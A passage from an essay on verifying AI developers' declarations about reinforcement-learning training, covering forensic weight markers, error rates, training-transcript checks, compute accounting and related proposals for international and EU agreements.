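If a second test with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the probability of a violation would rise from 32 to 81 per cent, provided the two tests were independent. If the second test instead flagged half of the compliant models that the first wrongly flagged, and 95 per cent of the violators that the first caught, two alarms would raise the probability to only 47 per cent.

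The proposed markers of RL are likely to overlap. Small training steps alone can produce high update sparsity, a nearly unchanged spectrum and a low KL divergence, so an inspector who multiplied their likelihood ratios would be counting much the same evidence several times. To combine the markers properly, researchers would need to measure how often the markers occur together in models trained with and without RL.

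Error rates measured on small open models may also be wrong for frontier models. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 33 billion parameters and short RL runs on maths, while a commercial model may go through several rounds of SFT, preference training and RL on many kinds of task. If the false-alarm rate were 30 per cent instead of 10, only about one alarm in seven would be right.

To show directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 10 per cent, researchers would have to test 29 independent compliant models without a false alarm. They would need about 300 to show that it is below 1 per cent. Few frontier models have a publicly known training history, and several versions of one model would not count as independent examples.

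Developers can also weaken the markers through ordinary choices about precision, learning rate, later fine-tuning or merging, which they make for reasons unrelated to inspection. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that a developer didn't use RL, and it isn't evidence of concealment.

### What cooperation changes

A cooperating developer could supply the checkpoint from just before RL, the full recipe and the computing time for repeat runs. Inspectors could then train reference models from that checkpoint with known methods and the declared learning rate, instead of relying on thresholds from unrelated models. This would rule out many of the alternative explanations, although the number of repeat runs they could do would still limit their confidence.

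Forensic methods are most reliable when inspectors have all this material, but inspectors could then also repeat part of the declared training and check whether it leads to the released weights. That would test the declaration more directly than looking for typical marks of RL, so inspectors have the least need for forensic methods in this case.

If a developer offers only a public interface, inspectors have to rely on the model's text output and perhaps some token probabilities. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products miss systems that a company uses only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise the inspectors' queries and give misleading answers. Even honest answers show how a model behaves, but inspectors may need to know how the developer trained it.

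A developer's refusal to provide more evidence could itself support a finding. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a violation, and that an AI agreement could make non-cooperation a procedural violation. If the agreement required developers to hand over checkpoints, failing to do so would be a much firmer basis for a finding than unusually uniform text.

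### Evidence from the training process

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, developed a set of checks that they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier picks some segments of the run, repeats the training in each, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. If A is the checkpoint at the start of a segment, B is the developer's next one and B′ is the verifier's version of B, then

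error = (distance from B to B′) / (average of the distances from A to B and from A to B′)

If both versions moved 10 units from A and ended up 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1. Hardware noise usually prevents an exact match, so the verifier has to set a limit on the error. A stricter limit catches more false transcripts but also rejects more honest ones.

Repeating every segment would cost as much as the original training. Choi and colleagues therefore added a cheaper test, based on their finding that a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just seen. They measure

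memorisation = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on the training text)

Choi and colleagues propose checking a developer's training transcript by measuring how strongly the model has memorised a given text. Memorisation should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the model trains on that text, and it did in GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the larger of which had 1 billion parameters. The verifier can test every segment of the training run this way using a small sample of the data. The developer must also set the initial weights and data order using a random seed derived from the dataset, which makes it much harder to construct a false transcript that leads to the same model. The checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the checks are provably secure, and the verifier has to see the developer's weights and data.

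RL weakens some of these protections. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can't fix the order of the data in advance if the model generates it during training. The memorisation test would probably also need to change, because RL makes failed rollouts less likely rather than more.

A verifier could instead regenerate a random sample of the rollouts, since each is an ordinary output of an earlier version of the model. Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce text generation exactly if the developer records the weights, the type of hardware, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests the model processed together. For RL, the developer would have to keep every version of the model that generated rollouts. Update sparsity could make this practical, because the developer could save only the weights that changed at each step, which were about 1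 per cent of the stored weights in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments. The developer would also have to keep records of discarded rollouts.

The number of checks needn't grow with the size of the run. If a fraction p of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya calculates that a verifier who finds no problem in 300 checks can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the records are false. This holds whether there are a thousand records or a billion.

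### Records from chips and data centres

A perfect transcript doesn't show that the developer has declared every run. To find undeclared ones, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which compares the time that chips were active with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (a chip's maximum operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

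Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the work achieves. If an honest developer used a million chip-hours at 20 per cent utilisation, but the verifier assumed 40 per cent, the declared work would account for only 500,000 chip-hours, and the developer would seem to be hiding how it used the rest. This error may be especially likely with RL, because generating text one token at a time usually uses chips less efficiently than training on it. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic estimates of utilisation and helping developers reach the assumed level.

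Simpler monitoring could miss much of RL. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still run a model but can't easily join a large training run. This would usefully restrict pretraining, but RL generates rollouts by running a model, so the limit might leave much of RL's computation unaffected.

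Network taps, which copy the data passing between computers, could provide more detailed records. In Cankaya's design, the taps send the verifier only hashes, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The developer keeps the data and must produce any part the verifier later asks for, which a secure facility inside the data centre then checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such records as raw evidence of compute use, which a verifier would still need to check for accuracy and compliance.

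Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it performed a computation without disclosing the weights or data, might eventually remove the need to reveal even a sample. They are still very slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Without the proof, the chip could process them in under a second. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of training. They also list 13 open problems. Their design is for pretraining, so it would not settle how to verify RL.

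Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, whereas many technical measures still need to be built or tested. An employee who worked on RL could describe a hidden run that left no recognisable mark in the final weights. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, but automating AI research could reduce the number of people who know about each run.

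### What the verification proposals include

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include rerunning declared workloads. None of the comparison's categories covers forensic inspection of finished weights, partly because it is limited to agreements that work by controlling hardware.

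*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers restrictions on research, where examining models might seem more useful. Of its 28 mechanisms, the closest to detecting RL is testing models for unexplained capability gains. Scher puts this eleventh of the 12 measures for declared organisations, which are listed roughly in order of priority. Such a test could show that a model had improved, but RL would be only one possible explanation.

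The proposals contain little about RL specifically. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining and say that later agreements may need to cover post-training or the running of models. Baker and colleagues identify RL as an exception to the check on data order. Cankaya considers a model's total training compute too coarse a measure for many rules and leaves open how much covert RL would matter.

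For the European Union, the most relevant document is by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published this external study, but its conclusions are not necessarily the Commission's. The study recommends that developers report two estimates of training compute:

hardware estimate = number of chips × maximum speed × training time × utilisation

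model estimate = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben and colleagues would treat figures that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and that comparing figures from the same developer can't detect fraudulent reporting. Cloud companies' records would be a more independent check, but around three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so regulators would need cooperation from other governments or voluntary disclosure.

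RL could make the hardware estimate more than twice the model estimate even when the developer reports honestly. In the earlier example, where the developer of a 32-billion-parameter model discarded nine-tenths of the generated text, the actual total is about four times the model estimate. A good hardware estimate should come close to that total. A regulator who saw only the gap couldn't tell this developer from one that had under-reported its training by the same factor.

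Erben and colleagues count RL compute towards the legal total, because the model's own outputs determine what it learns from next. They exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse. Under this rule, generating answers during RL would count, but generating a stored set for rejection-sampling fine-tuning arguably would not. The training method therefore matters legally, even though the two methods can leave similar traces. They acknowledge having limited insight into how developers use RL to improve reasoning, and say that definitive guidance would require more technical detail.

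The study does give finished models a small role. Regulators could infer a model's pretraining compute from its benchmark scores and investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This method uses performance as evidence of compute and doesn't look for a mark of RL in the weights. It is a reasonable way to choose cases for review, but efficient RL or SFT on a stronger model's answers could also produce an unusually good score.

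### A cheap check on declarations

The best argument for forensic inspection is that it takes few resources once the verifier has the checkpoints, since comparing two sets of weights requires no special chips and no repeat of the training. The verifier can also inspect models trained before any monitoring began. Some declarations are specific enough that inspection could disprove them. For example, the verifier might find that the named base checkpoint is unrelated to the finished model, or that a weight moved further than the declared number of steps allows.

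Forensic checks could also make a false declaration harder to maintain, because the weights would have to be consistent with the training records and with what employees reported. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that attempts to evade one of their weaker checks may trigger another. Several of the tests they suggest for training transcripts are already forensic, such as looking for sudden jumps in the size of weight changes and checking whether each checkpoint shows memorization of its most recent training data.

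However, a contradiction may have an innocent cause, such as the poor documentation that seemed to explain the mismatch in Singh's study of the robot simulator. Investigating such cases takes time and may expose trade secrets. Passing the checks could also give false reassurance, since a developer might have declared the right method but understated the compute, or withheld its most important model.

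The case against forensic evidence is convincing if inspectors would treat a result as a finding, but much weaker if they use it to decide which parts of a training run to check. A verifier can realistically repeat only a small part of a long run, and Choi and colleagues suggest repeating a suspicious segment to test whether the developer recorded it faithfully. Unusual weight changes could help the verifier choose some of those segments, with the rest selected at random so that the developer couldn't predict them. Any finding would then depend on whether the repeated training matched the declaration.
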